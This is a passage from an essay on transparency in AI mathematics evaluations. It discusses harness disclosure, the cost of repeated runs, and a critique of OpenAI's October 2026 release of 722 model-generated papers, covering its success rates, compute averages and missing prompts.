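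Companies have a commercial reason to keep their harnesses and their models' full reasoning secret. A company could still run its model a second time in a public harness, as a reference point. It could also disclose which tools the model had, how many tokens it used, how many attempts it made and whether people intervened, without revealing the harness's design. The token budget alone would have explained a good deal about o3-mini's two FrontierMath scores. Or the company could let somebody else run the private system. Anthropic provided a harness for First Proof's October round, which had the same 24 hours as the other systems and no human input.

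The cost objection is the strongest of the three, because attempting each Erdős problem once can cost $20,400 per model. Ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend for small contests, would cost $204,000, and most of that would go to problems the model has almost no chance of solving.

Only the baseline, the ablations and some of the error bars require additional runs. An evaluator only has to write down or upload the other items. Where repetition is expensive, an evaluator can repeat part of the test. Five more attempts at each of the two problems that Astra solved would cost at most $3,000, and five more at each of ten randomly chosen failures would cost at most $15,000. It is important to include some of the successes, because retrying only the failures can raise a score but never lower it.

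### What OpenAI disclosed in October

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a good test of whether companies have started to respond to such criticism. OpenAI published 722 papers, all produced by an internal model, on 372 open problems. It had consulted AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study who advise AI companies on releasing mathematical results. OpenAI had first approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and have no power over companies' decisions.

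OpenAI disclosed considerably more about these results than it had in August. This time it said how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that OpenAI was publishing ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

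Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The success rate is therefore about 9% if every problem counts and 6% if only full solutions do. Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

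They also compare the 9% with a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is unlikely to have become worse at mathematics, so the difference presumably comes from the choice of problems. Reporting the number of problems attempted is therefore of limited use without a list of them.

The computing figure is similarly limited because it is an average over results. If each unsuccessful problem also took three hours, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every problem in the release. The average also leaves out at least one of the most important results, a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain strip. OpenAI said the proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues suspect it took far more than three hours.

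The August figure now looks less precise too. OpenAI calculated its limit of $2,000 per problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, although the model was an early version of Astra. Epoch AI had to correct the same substitution. If the ratio of 1.8 to 2.0 from the Erdős run applies, the limit was between $3,600 and $4,000 at Astra's eventual prices.

Only ten of the October results came with their prompts, so readers can't check how much guidance the prompts for the other 362 contained. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't mention any attempt by an older model at the same 4,000 problems. The proofs show that the new model can do a great deal of mathematics, but they don't show how much of it GPT-5.6 Sol could have done with the same prompts and the same three hours.
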